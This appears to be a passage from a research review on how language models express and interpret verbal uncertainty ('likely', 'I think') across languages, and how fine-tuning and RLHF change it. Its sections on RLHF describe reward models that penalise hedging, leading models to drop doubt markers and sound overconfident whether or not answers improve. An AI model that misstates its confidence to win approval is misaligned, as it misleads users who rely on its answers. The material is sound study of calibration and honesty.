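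The main obstacle may be how a model judges its confidence, rather than how it chooses words. GPT-5.4 chose its terms consistently across subjects when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues supplied the probabilities. Giving the other models the forecast's most likely probability and the amount of evidence behind it also made their performance vary less between subjects, though it didn't make their choices more accurate. A model that hedges its own answer has to judge its confidence itself before it can choose a word. If that judgment varies between tasks, a better table matching words to probabilities won't fix the problem. Software that estimates the model's confidence for each answer and then picks the word would have a better chance.

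## Does the meaning survive a change of language?

A word like "likely" usually keeps roughly the same place on the scale from impossible to certain in another language, but the probability it conveys often shifts by 5 to 20 percentage points, and a careless translation can shift it much further. The evidence is better for human readers than for models. Most models are also less accurate outside English, so they are wrong more often when they use the same confident phrase.

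### How people read translated IPCC terms

In all 17 languages of Budescu's survey, people took the IPCC's probability terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University gives the example of a sentence saying that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean more than 90%, but the vast majority of participants put it at around 70%.

A pattern that holds in every language doesn't prove that the words mean the same thing in each, because confused readers pull the average towards the middle. Suppose 70% of readers in one country take "very likely" to mean 90%, and the other 30% find the translation puzzling and answer 50%. The average is 78%. If everyone in a second country reads the term as 78%, the averages match even though only the first country has a translation problem.

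Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, looked more closely at two languages. They asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, a city in eastern China, what probability each of the IPCC's seven terms implied. They then repeated the study with 80 people in a London park and 105 in a Jinan park. Nobody saw the IPCC's ranges. These are the Chinese readings of the three strongest terms:

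| IPCC term | IPCC range | Chinese wording | Median, students | Median, park visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "virtually certain" | above 99% | *jīhū quèdìng* | 86.5% | 80% |
| "very likely" | above 90% | *hěn kěnéng* | 70% | 70% |
| "likely" | above 66% | *kěnéng* | 50% | 50% |

For terms other than "about as likely as not", the Chinese students' answers were on average about 20 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 32 for the British students. The Chinese students also disagreed more with one another. The middle half of their answers covered about 26 points per term, compared with about 13 for the British students.

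The translation explains at least some of this. The Chinese version of the IPCC's 2007 report translated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng* ("impossible") and "exceptionally unlikely" as *jīhū bù kěnéng* ("almost impossible"). Taken literally, the term for a chance of up to 33% therefore meant a smaller chance than the term for less than 1%. Among the Chinese students, 51% took *bù kěnéng* to mean a 0% chance. Harris and colleagues used a better translation of "unlikely" in their main comparison.

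The mistake also casts doubt on the translation of "likely". *Bù* means "not", so if *bù kěnéng* means "impossible", *kěnéng* should mean roughly "possible". The readings fit this, as the Chinese median of 50% is much nearer to the pooled English average for "possible" (46%) than to the one for "likely" (66%). Harris and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Chinese speakers used *kěnéng* for anything from 20% to 95%. Chinese readers may have much the same idea of "likely" as British readers, and the IPCC may have given them a word with a different meaning. This can't explain the low readings of "virtually certain", though, because its translation doesn't contain *kěnéng*.

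One badly matched word can also make readers seem confused about the whole scale. Only 6% of the Chinese students put the seven terms in the IPCC's order, compared with 37% of the British students. But a tie counted as a failure, and the Chinese medians for "likely" and "about as likely as not" were equal. The gap was smaller among park visitors, with 9% of the Chinese and 20% of the British getting the order right. The British visitors also had trouble with the terms at the bottom of the scale, giving answers closer to 50% than the Chinese visitors did. The researchers overheard one British visitor say she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

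### Separating translation from culture

Harris and colleagues don't try to work out how much of the difference comes from the words and how much from the people, which would take at least three groups. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, compared American accountants who read terms from international accounting standards in English with German-speaking accountants who read them in either German or English. They call it a culture effect when Americans and German speakers give different numbers for the same English phrase, and a translation effect when German speakers give different numbers for the English phrase and its German version.

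The 16 English expressions had 21 German translations because the standards sometimes translate one phrase in several ways. When each group read the expressions in its own language, eight of the 21 pairs differed significantly. Doupnik and Richter attribute six of these differences to culture alone, one to translation alone and one to both. The pairs for "probable" and "likely" did not differ significantly.

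"Virtually certain" shows why the third group matters:

| Readers | Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| American accountants | "virtually certain" | 91.75% |
| German-speaking accountants | "virtually certain" | 86.24% |
| German-speaking accountants | "so gut wie sicher" | 91.87% |

There seems to be a culture effect of −5.5 points and a translation effect of +5.6. These cancel out, so a study that compared only the first and last rows would find no difference.

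But a simpler explanation is that the German speakers in the middle row were reading a foreign language. Suppose that people in both countries take the phrase in their own language to mean 92%, but are less sure of a foreign phrase and give a more cautious 86%. The experiment would then show a culture effect of −6 and a translation effect of +6, even though the two cultures agree and the translation is perfect. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) gives this idea some support, as its two experiments found that using a foreign language in itself affects how people interpret such terms.

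Other results from the German speakers are also consistent with an effect of reading in a foreign language. When Doupnik and Richter compared the answers of 31 accountants who had read both versions, eight pairs of phrases differed significantly, and in all eight the German phrase got the more extreme number. But some differences between the languages are real, because foreign-language reading can't explain those that remained when both groups read their own language, as with "expected" and "not probable".

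Language seems to matter more than nationality. Doupnik and Richter found almost no differences between German, Austrian and Swiss accountants who read the German terms, though only eight of them were Austrian. The width of the range that people gave for a term mostly didn't differ between the three main groups, so at least among accountants, the width was more consistent across groups than the probability level.

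### Drawing the probability instead of naming it

Rakotondravony (2022), in *Probablement, Likely, Wahrscheinlich?*, used pictures instead of numbers. The participants were native speakers of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin, fifty for each language. For each of 18 expressions in their own language, they drew a grid of 100 icons to show the probability it expressed. They also chose expressions to describe ready-made grids. Native speakers had agreed on the translations beforehand, which makes a mistake like the IPCC's less likely.

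Several translations conveyed significantly higher or lower probabilities than their English counterparts. Speakers of all five languages chose similar words for chances above 80%, but differed more at moderate and low probabilities. To describe a grid showing a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 expressions, while Mandarin speakers used only seven.

A few broad words could explain both the Mandarin result and the scattered readings that Harris and colleagues found in Jinan, although the two findings seem to conflict. If a word covers everything from 20% to 95%, most speakers can agree that it suits a 40% chance. But readers still have to guess which part of that range the writer meant, so their interpretations can vary widely.

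### The same expressions in English and Chinese

If the shared-meaning view is right, a model should read a Chinese phrase as Chinese speakers do. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put 17 expressions into 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked models for the probability as a number. They translated the sentences into Chinese by hand. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered in both languages, and ERNIE-4, a model from the Chinese company Baidu trained mostly on Chinese text, answered in Chinese.

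Most of the gaps between languages were modest. These are three of the larger ones, measured between the median English and Chinese readings:

| Expression | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "highly likely" | 10 points | 10 points |
| "very good chance" | 15 points | 10 points |
| "we doubt" | 65 points | 40 points |

English readers put "we doubt" well below 50%, so a shift of 65 points must be upwards. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 must therefore have rated a statement with this phrase as probably true.

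The most likely cause of the shift is the translation. The usual Chinese word for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", and often does before a statement of fact. "We doubt it is a military airfield" means that it probably isn't one, while "we suspect it is a military airfield" means that it probably is. Tang and colleagues list their Chinese sentences with a blank where the expression goes, so the list doesn't show whether they used *huáiyí*. But ERNIE-4's reading also differed by 40 points from that of people who had read "we doubt" in English, and a model that learned mostly from Chinese is unlikely to have misunderstood such a common word. All three models may have read the Chinese phrase correctly, in which case the shift isn't evidence of how well they understand doubt.

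A smaller slip in the paper shows how easily this problem arises. Its worked example in Chinese gives the expression as *kěnéng*, but the full prompt contains *hěn kěnéng*. In Jinan, people's median readings of the two phrases differed by 20 points, which is larger than any of the models' gaps in the table except the one for "we doubt".

The study also has no Chinese readers to compare the models with. It compares ERNIE-4's Chinese answers with a survey of 123 people who read the expressions in English. A 10-point gap between a model's English and Chinese readings could therefore be a mistake or match a real difference between English and Chinese speakers. The models are also several generations old.

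### More hedges in Japanese, and readers who discount them

The experiments so far gave people or models a phrase to interpret. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied the phrases that models choose. They asked GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, three times each. Every prompt contained ten sample answers, five with expressions of certainty and five with expressions of uncertainty, which native speakers had supplied. Three raters per language sorted the expressions GPT-4o used into weak, moderate and strong.

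GPT-4o's mix of weak and strong markers differed greatly between languages. Weak markers, such as "I think", made up 59% of its markers in Japanese, but 9% in French and 4% in English. Strong markers made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. Linguists have reported roughly the same pattern in human speakers, who hedge more in Japanese and use more strong markers in German and Mandarin. This is good evidence that the model adapts to the language instead of translating its English phrasing. But each language had its own sample answers and its own raters, so some of the difference may come from which phrases the native speakers supplied and how the raters distinguished weak markers from moderate ones.

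The accuracy of the boosted answers also changed with the language. Rathi and colleagues report how often answers with strong markers were wrong, which gives marker accuracy for boosters as a group:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers | 81% | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, answers with boosters | 89% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all answers | 59% | 37% | 23% | 31% |
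| Llama-3.1-8B, answers with boosters | 62% | 37% | 23% | 30% |

The accuracy of GPT-4o's boosted answers stayed within five points across these four languages, and was 82% in Mandarin. In every language, these answers were right more often than the model's answers in general, so its boosters carried some information. The smaller Llama model's boosters were almost useless. The accuracy of its boosted answers fell from 62% in English to 23% in German only because the model's overall accuracy fell, just as marker accuracy varies with difficulty from one dataset to the next.

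To see how readers respond, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. After a question such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", they saw only the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The study did not include a Mandarin group because the models produced too few weak markers in that language.

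The same people read both languages, so differences between populations can't explain the results. In Japanese, participants were more willing to rely on answers with any kind of marker, including hedges. They relied on 79% of boosted answers in Japanese, compared with an average of 66% in English across all three groups. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

A model can hedge more in one language than in another without readers relying on it less overall, if they rely more on hedged answers in that language. Suppose a model hedges 20% of its English answers, and readers rely on 30% of the hedged answers and 70% of the others. They rely on 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62% of all answers. In Japanese, the model hedges 60% of its answers. If readers relied on each kind of answer at the same rate as in English, they would rely on 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46% of all answers.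 But if they rely on 55% of the hedged answers and 75% of the others, the total is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 75 = 63%, about the same as in English.

Discounting Japanese hedges may be sensible, though. If speakers often hedge out of politeness, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt, as with the French doctor's "possibly". GPT-4o's results also suggest this. Its Japanese answers were right 77% of the time overall, and 85% of the time when they included a booster. Even if the 41% of answers without a weak marker were all as accurate as the boosted ones, the hedged answers would have been right about 71% of the time, so a reader who ignored the hedges would usually have got the right answer.

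Rathi and colleagues conclude that Japanese users face a greater risk, because 11.7% of GPT-4o's boosted answers in Japanese would be both wrong and relied on, compared with 7.5% in English. To get these figures, they multiplied the share of boosted exam answers that were wrong by the share of boosted geography answers that people relied on. This leaves out how often the model uses boosters in each language. Boosters made up 42% of its English markers, so about 3.1% of its English answers would be boosted, wrong and relied on. The Japanese figure is higher only if boosters make up more than about 27% of its Japanese markers.

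### Seven languages and 560 expressions

Terranova and colleagues cover the most languages of the studies with model-written phrases. In each language, 7 to 10 native speakers rated 80 expressions. Averaging their lower and upper bounds over all 80 gives a rough level for each language:

| Language | Average midpoint | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 58% | 22 points |
| Hindi | 54% | 29 points |
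| Chinese | 53% | 24 points |
| English | 50% | 23 points |
| French | 50% | 25 points |
| German | 49% | 24 points |
| Japanese | 47% | 26 points |

The differences between languages were significant at all four levels of certainty. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the least certain expressions, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most certain ones.

However, GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, after a prompt asking for high, moderate, low and lowest confidence, so they were not translations of the same phrases. If its "lowest" phrases expressed more confidence in Italian than in German, the Italian numbers would be higher even if Italians and Germans interpreted equivalent phrases the same way. A second round of rewriting, with special instructions for most of the languages, may have added to the differences. The results show how users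 in each language would interpret GPT-5 mini's phrases, which matters to a developer, but they don't show that any particular word changes its meaning in translation.

The number of annotators is also small. The statistical test compares 20 expressions per language at each level, but the same people rated all of them. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 8-point gap between Italian and English is less than twice that, so it could come from happening to recruit a few Italians who tend to give high ratings.

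The rule for excluding annotators may also have hidden real differences. The researchers dropped anyone who gave a high-certainty phrase a minimum below 40%, or a low-certainty phrase a maximum above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, two of the ten Chinese speakers and one of the ten Japanese speakers, but no speakers of the four European languages. Some were probably careless, but the rule would also exclude anyone who took such phrases to be less extreme than the researchers expected, which is the kind of difference they were looking for.

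Terranova and colleagues found that language accounted for about 39% of the variation among the least certain expressions and 36% among the most certain, but only 14% among the moderate ones. Language can account for a larger share at the ends of the scale even if the gaps between languages are no larger there, because phrases near the ends have less room to vary. For example, if two languages differ by 10 points on average, language accounts for half of the variance when expressions within each language have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only a fifth when the standard deviation is 10 points. The finding is therefore compatible with Rakotondravony's finding that people in different languages choose similar words for chances above 80%.

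Japanese speakers also disagreed more among themselves. For 25% of the Japanese expressions, annotators' ranges fell into two groups that didn't overlap, compared with 14% in English and 1% in Chinese. Some Japanese phrases contained two hedges, as in "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Annotators seemed to disagree about whether these phrases meant almost no confidence or only moderate doubt.

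Terranova and colleagues also measured calibration, putting the same 1,000 questions in each language to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models were best calibrated in English, and the difference was significant for every language except French. Language still made a difference after the researchers controlled for accuracy. But these figures pool five ways of measuring confidence, only two of which use hedges. They show that these models' confidence is generally less reliable outside English, but not whether this is true of their hedges in particular.

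### Languages with less training data

We have little evidence about languages with less training text. Rathi and colleagues and Terranova and colleagues both chose languages with plenty of data, partly because annotators are easier to recruit for them, and both warn that their results may not hold for other languages. Hindi had the widest ranges and lost the most annotators, but seven people are too few to show whether Hindi phrases are vaguer.

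Marker accuracy will probably be lower in such languages, since it tends to follow overall accuracy. Official support for a language is a poor guide to how much lower it will be. Meta lists German as a supported language for its Llama-3.1 models, but not Japanese or Mandarin, yet both models that Rathi and colleagues tested did worst in German.

It is harder to predict how a model will choose its hedges. GPT-4o could pick up Japanese habits because its training text contains a lot of Japanese. In a language with less training text, a model might carry over English habits. Rathi and colleagues raise this possibility, citing earlier work in which a multilingual model picked up an "English accent" in its grammar. If people hedge more in that language than in English, such a model would sound surer than an equally confident human speaker.

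### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would start with several candidate translations for each marker. Native speakers of both languages would rate the candidates, and the researchers would pair markers by their membership functions, as Budescu and Karelitz did for individual students. This method would probably have paired *kěnéng* with "possible" instead of "likely", and would have caught a translation of "we doubt" that meant "we suspect".

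The readers would need to form at least four groups, with native speakers of each language reading either their own language or the other one. Doupnik and Richter had three of these. Adding Americans who read German would show whether people tend to give less extreme numbers to phrases in a foreign language, whichever language it is. Each group would also need many more than ten people. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 140 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

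For the models, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both languages and record, for each pair of markers, how the model interprets each marker, how confident it is when it uses that marker, and how often its answers with that marker are right. Tang and colleagues measured only interpretation. Rathi and colleagues measured how often answers were right, but for groups of markers whose members differed between languages.

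Harris and colleagues propose printing a numerical range beside the word, which would avoid much of this work because numbers don't need translating. Fordham University reports that in Budescu's survey, adding numbers doubled the rate at which people interpreted the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended. But a chatbot's numbers would have to be based on how often it is right in the language it is using. Llama-3.1-8B's boosted answers were right 62% of the time in English and 23% of the time in German. Printing the English figure beside the German answers would leave readers worse off than giving them no number at all.

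## Does further training change what a model's hedges mean?

Further training can change how often a model hedges and how closely its hedges match its confidence. It is unclear whether it also changes the number a model gives when asked what "likely" means. No published study appears to have tested the same model on a list of such words before and after fine-tuning. Liu and Cohan leave the comparison between the effects of supervised training and RLHF to future work. Petridis and colleagues found similar round-trip errors in GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but each release could be internally consistent and still give "likely" a different number from the previous release.

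### What training can move

Training can change the accuracy of a marker without changing how anyone reads it. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and 60% of its "likely" answers are to easy questions. Those answers are right 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70% of the time. The table shows what happens if training changes when the model says "likely", how good it is at hard questions, or both:

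| | "Likely" answers that are to easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Accuracy of "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Model says "likely" more on hard questions | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Model gets better at hard questions | 60% | 65% | 80% |
| Both | 20% | 65% | 70% |

In the last row, the model now uses "likely" mostly on hard questions, and the word's accuracy is unchanged only because the model has improved. A developer who checked only marker accuracy would miss both changes.

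Further training could change how a model interprets a word without changing how the model uses it. For example, a model that took "likely" to mean 70% before training might take it to mean 80% afterward. It would then interpret a doctor's letter that a user pastes in differently, but it could still choose the same words in its own answers.

Training can also raise marker internal confidence by itself, if it makes a model's answers more repetitive without making them right more often.

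### Before and after instruction tuning

Terranova and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models from five families. Instruction tuning improved the calibration of the models' stated confidence, whether expressed as hedges or percentages. It generally worsened the calibration of their internal confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities of the answer letters and how often ten repeated answers agreed. But it made those internal measures more useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

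These two internal effects can occur together if tuning makes a model more confident in all its answers. Suppose a base model has 60% confidence in half its answers and 80% in the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. After tuning, it has 85% confidence in one half, which is right 55% of the time, and 99% in the other, which is right 85% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 70%. The AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.68, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 22 points. If the model kept writing "likely" in the same places, its internal confidence in those places would rise too.

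The improvement in stated confidence is harder to interpret. Terranova and colleagues converted every hedge to a number with the same tool, which they built from human ratings, so each phrase got the same number before and after tuning. Any improvement in the hedges' calibration must therefore have come from the models choosing different phrases or getting different questions right. The researchers attribute the improvement to tuned models being better at following instructions and producing structured output. A base model that has to fill in a line marked "Confidence" may write something that isn't a hedge, so part of the gain could come from tuned models filling in the line as asked. The finding also combines hedges and percentages, so it is unclear how much the calibration of hedges alone changed.

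*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested how "possibly" and "certainly" affect a model's confidence in the rest of a sentence. It compared the probabilities a model gave to versions of a factual statement with different endings, such as different countries where a person might have died, and then inserted one of the two words into every version. If "certainly" acts as a booster, it should make the model more confident in its preferred ending. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, it reduced overconfidence instead.

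That surprising result is weak evidence that tuning reversed the meaning of "certainly". "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan" is an odd sentence, and odd wording could lower a model's confidence in how the sentence ends. "Possibly" also reduced overconfidence. Inserting a neutral phrase such as "as it happens" would show how much of the effect comes from adding any words. The models also didn't choose the marker themselves, so the experiment reveals little about what "certainly" means in their own answers.

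### How human preferences discourage hedging

The evidence that RLHF changes how often models hedge is clearer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained with RLHF. The first two produced more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version produced more boosters. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. The GPT-3 comparison suggests that RLHF caused the reversal, although the three versions may have differed in other ways.

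The researchers then examined datasets of the kind used to train reward models on human preferences. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 8% less often than boosted ones and 9% less often than plain ones. So annotators seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty, though they may also have rejected some hedged texts because the answers were worse.

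A reward model trained on such data had a much stronger bias. It scored answers to questions about capital cities, phrased in 30 different ways. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82 and answers with hedges −1.86. Reward models usually turn a difference in scores, *d*, into a probability of preferring one answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

By this formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged answers means the reward model would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. A model in training could therefore get a much higher reward by dropping "I think", whether or not its answer improved.

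When training makes a model hedge less, the meaning of its remaining hedges doesn't always change. Suppose a model writes "I think" in 100 answers, 60 of which are right. If training removes the phrase from 70 of them at random, about 60% of the remaining 30 will still be right. If training removes it mainly from answers the model is fairly sure of, perhaps only 10 of the remaining 30 will be right. "I think" then means a 33% chance of being right instead of 60%, and the other 70 answers, 50 of them right, are now unhedged. The phrase appears 70% less often in both cases.

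The surviving hedges carried some information in the nine public models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023. On multiple-choice questions with four options, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of answers with boosters. Random guessing would get 25% right, so hedged answers were only a little better than guesses. These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't include their accuracy before RLHF.

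Later researchers have tried to change the incentive. Ulmer and colleagues describe work that adapts two standard training algorithms, DPO and PPO, to reward well-judged numerical confidence, partly by fine-tuning the reward model. Other methods avoid the effect of annotators' dislike of hedging by building preference pairs from existing data instead of asking people which answer they like.

### Teaching a human scale

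Developers can also teach a model what its hedges should mean. Eikema and colleagues used Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on its own answers with hedges added. They took ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 trivia questions and checked each answer against the other nine. If six of the nine are consistent with the claim that Woody Allen directed a film, the model's confidence is 67%, which falls within the range for "likely" on their survey-based scale. The training example then becomes "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film".

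The method doesn't need correct answers to train on. It matches the model's internal confidence when it uses a word like "likely" to how people read that word, but it doesn't control how often those answers are correct. If the model names the same wrong director for a film every time, training teaches it to say "certain".

Eikema and colleagues scored the models by the gap between the confidence an answer expressed and the model's own confidence, giving equal weight to each level of confidence. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its own confidence averages 50% across the levels. These are the results on new questions from the same dataset:

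| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Training helped much more than asking the model to hedge. It reduced accuracy slightly, by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points for OLMo 2 13B on three sets of questions.

The researchers then taught OLMo 2 13B a different scale, with "reasonably possible" in place of "likely" and "good chance" in place of "quite likely". It scored 0.80, slightly better than with the original scale. A model therefore seems able to learn whichever reasonable scale its developer picks, which supports the view that a published scale should fix the meaning. However, GPT-5 judged how confident the answers sounded, and the researchers had changed the examples in GPT-5's instructions to match the new scale. The score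 therefore shows that OLMo followed the scale, but not that ordinary readers would understand it.

Some of the trained model's answers would probably confuse readers. OLMo 2 13B used "impossible" in 34% of its answers and "almost impossible" in another 20%, because the scale assigns these words to confidence of 20% or less. Even if the low probability is accurate, a reader told that "it is impossible" that someone directed a film will take this as a denial, when the name is actually the model's answer.

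### How a reward gives a marker its meaning

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used rewards instead of examples. They trained a model to write a special marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, whenever its reasoning reached a point it was unsure about. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the marker appeared:

| Final answer | Without the marker | With the marker |
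|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

Using the marker more than twice also incurred a penalty. If we ignore that penalty, we can work out the marker's meaning from these numbers. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, it can expect 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 points without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when *p* is below 2/3.5, or about 57%, provided that writing it doesn't change the answer. If the developers raised the penalty for an unmarked wrong answer from 2 to 4, the threshold would rise to about 73%, so the marker would express less doubt, though it would look the same to a user.

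Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model probably didn't know more. It included a final answer line in 58.9% of its responses before training and 99.9% afterwards. Dividing accuracy by these shares gives about 30% before training and 29% after, so the gain may have come entirely from finishing more answers in the required format.

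Guo and colleagues also trained a separate version to state its confidence as a number after answering. If the model states a confidence *c*, its reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance (c = q). A developer who wanted to reward "likely" in this way would first have to assign it a number.

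This version provides some evidence on the difference between training on examples and training by reward, although for numbers instead of hedges:

| Training | Answers right | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| On examples with a target confidence | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| By reward | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Both kinds of training removed most of the confident errors, but training by reward produced much better calibration without lowering accuracy. Training might affect hedges differently, because a model can adjust a percentage by one point but has to jump from "likely" to "very likely".

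Guo and colleagues compared the model's internal representations before and after training, layer by layer, using a measure that equals 1 when the representations have the same geometry. The measure stayed close to 1 in every layer for the version that stated a number, but fell steadily in the later layers for the version that used the marker. Training also changed the marker version's word probabilities in the text around the marker, while the number version's changed mainly at the digits of the stated confidence.

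Guo and colleagues conclude that number training sharpened a representation of confidence that the model already had, while marker training created a new internal state. The measurements fit this, but the two versions also had different rewards and gave their signals at different points in the response, and either difference could have affected the result. The marker was also invented, so it had no earlier meaning to lose, and the experiment can't show what would happen to a word the model had already learned, such as "likely".

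### Whether a taught meaning lasts

A meaning taught on one set of questions can carry over to similar ones. Eikema and colleagues trained OLMo 2 13B only on PopQA. It scored 0.78 there, and 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. All three sets ask for short answers, so the result doesn't show whether the hedges would keep their meanings in a long medical explanation or a conversation. The score also combines all the hedges, so the meaning of one hedge could shift between tasks without changing the score much.

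The scale might not hold after further training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. "Wait" doesn't name a probability, but some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty count it as a sign of doubt. The researchers fine-tuned a small maths model on 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then used the word about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, its accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%, and it didn't use the word once in over 3 million tokens.

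The responses also became shorter, but the word also disappeared in a second experiment with a much higher length limit, so the limit wasn't the cause. When the researchers taught the model to write "Next," instead, reinforcement learning reduced that word to 12% of its earlier frequency. Much of the loss may therefore have occurred because the habit was recently learned, regardless of what the word means. A hedging scale taught with a few thousand examples could also disappear if later training rewards only right answers.

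Words that a model learns earlier and from more data may last longer. OLMo-3 7B picked up "wait" in the middle of its original training, before any reinforcement learning. When its developers then applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the word became more common, rising from 4.9 to 12.4 uses per 1,000 tokens. Its value as a warning also changed. Kou and colleagues gave the model partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error added, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

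| | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

If half the solutions contain an error, a solution followed by "wait" has a 70% chance of containing one before the training and a 74% chance after it. For a solution not followed by "wait", the chance falls from 40% to 26%. The word means almost the same as before, but its absence is now much better evidence that a solution is correct. A user who only checks solutions followed by "wait" would be safer after the training, though about one in four of the unchecked solutions would still contain an error.

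Reinforcement learning had less effect when it came after fine-tuning on examples and preferences. "Wait" and similar markers became slightly better at separating errors from correct steps in the 7-billion-parameter model and slightly worse in the 32-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to tell how much is due to the order of training and how much to chance.

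### When users have learned the old meaning

Users may also need time to adjust when a model's hedging changes. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which an AI agent answered 50 questions about capital cities. Participants saw each answer with its marker, chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Each group had 25 people.

In one group, Marvin used boosters only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, and participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another, five of Marvin's boosted answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Participants in that group made the correct choice 76% of the time in the rounds with overconfident answers and 86% in the later ones, even though Marvin's markers were perfectly reliable by then. The mistakes in boosted answers also made them slightly more willing to rely on hedged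 answers, although every hedged answer was wrong.

Early underconfidence did less lasting damage. In a third group, Marvin hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants scored 66% in the underconfident rounds but 98% later. After a developer corrects a model, users may therefore take longer to trust its boosters again if it was overconfident than if it was underconfident. The game gave feedback after every answer, which chatbot users rarely get, so they might take longer still.

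### A direct test

A direct test would compare the original model with two further-trained versions, one given the training under study and a control given the same amount of unrelated training. The control could learn to convert recipes into tables, for example, using text with no expressions of certainty or doubt. If the probability that "likely" stands for shifts by 8 points in the trained model and 7 in the control, most of the change probably comes from fine-tuning in general. Researchers should also repeat both kinds of training with several random seeds to see how much the results vary from run to run.

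All three versions need the same prompts, markers, questions and temperature, because a different prompt can look like a change in what the hedges mean. When Terranova and colleagues asked models for only an answer letter, the average calibration error of the models' letter probabilities was 0.11. It was 0.28 when they also asked for a hedge and gave five examples.

To measure how each version of the model reads the markers, the researchers could ask it for a number for every marker, using the prompt from Petridis and colleagues and several paraphrases of it. They should also test markers in a speaker's sentence, since a model might change how it interprets "likely" when someone else says it, even if its reading of the word alone stays the same.

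Researchers could measure marker internal confidence with Liu and Cohan's method. If a model's confidence varies across uses of a marker with a standard deviation of 17 points, as it did for one model's "likely" on PopQA, detecting a 5-point change in the average takes about 180 uses of the marker from each version of the model.

Marker accuracy alone can't distinguish a change in when the model uses a word from a change in how often it is right. To separate them, the researchers could ask the original model each question many times, then average its success rate over the questions on which the trained model says "likely". In the example where both changed, the original model would average 50% on those questions and the trained model 70%. The original model's own "likely" answers were also right 70% of the time, so the trained model uses the word on questions that were 20 points harder for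 the original model, and its better answers make up the difference.

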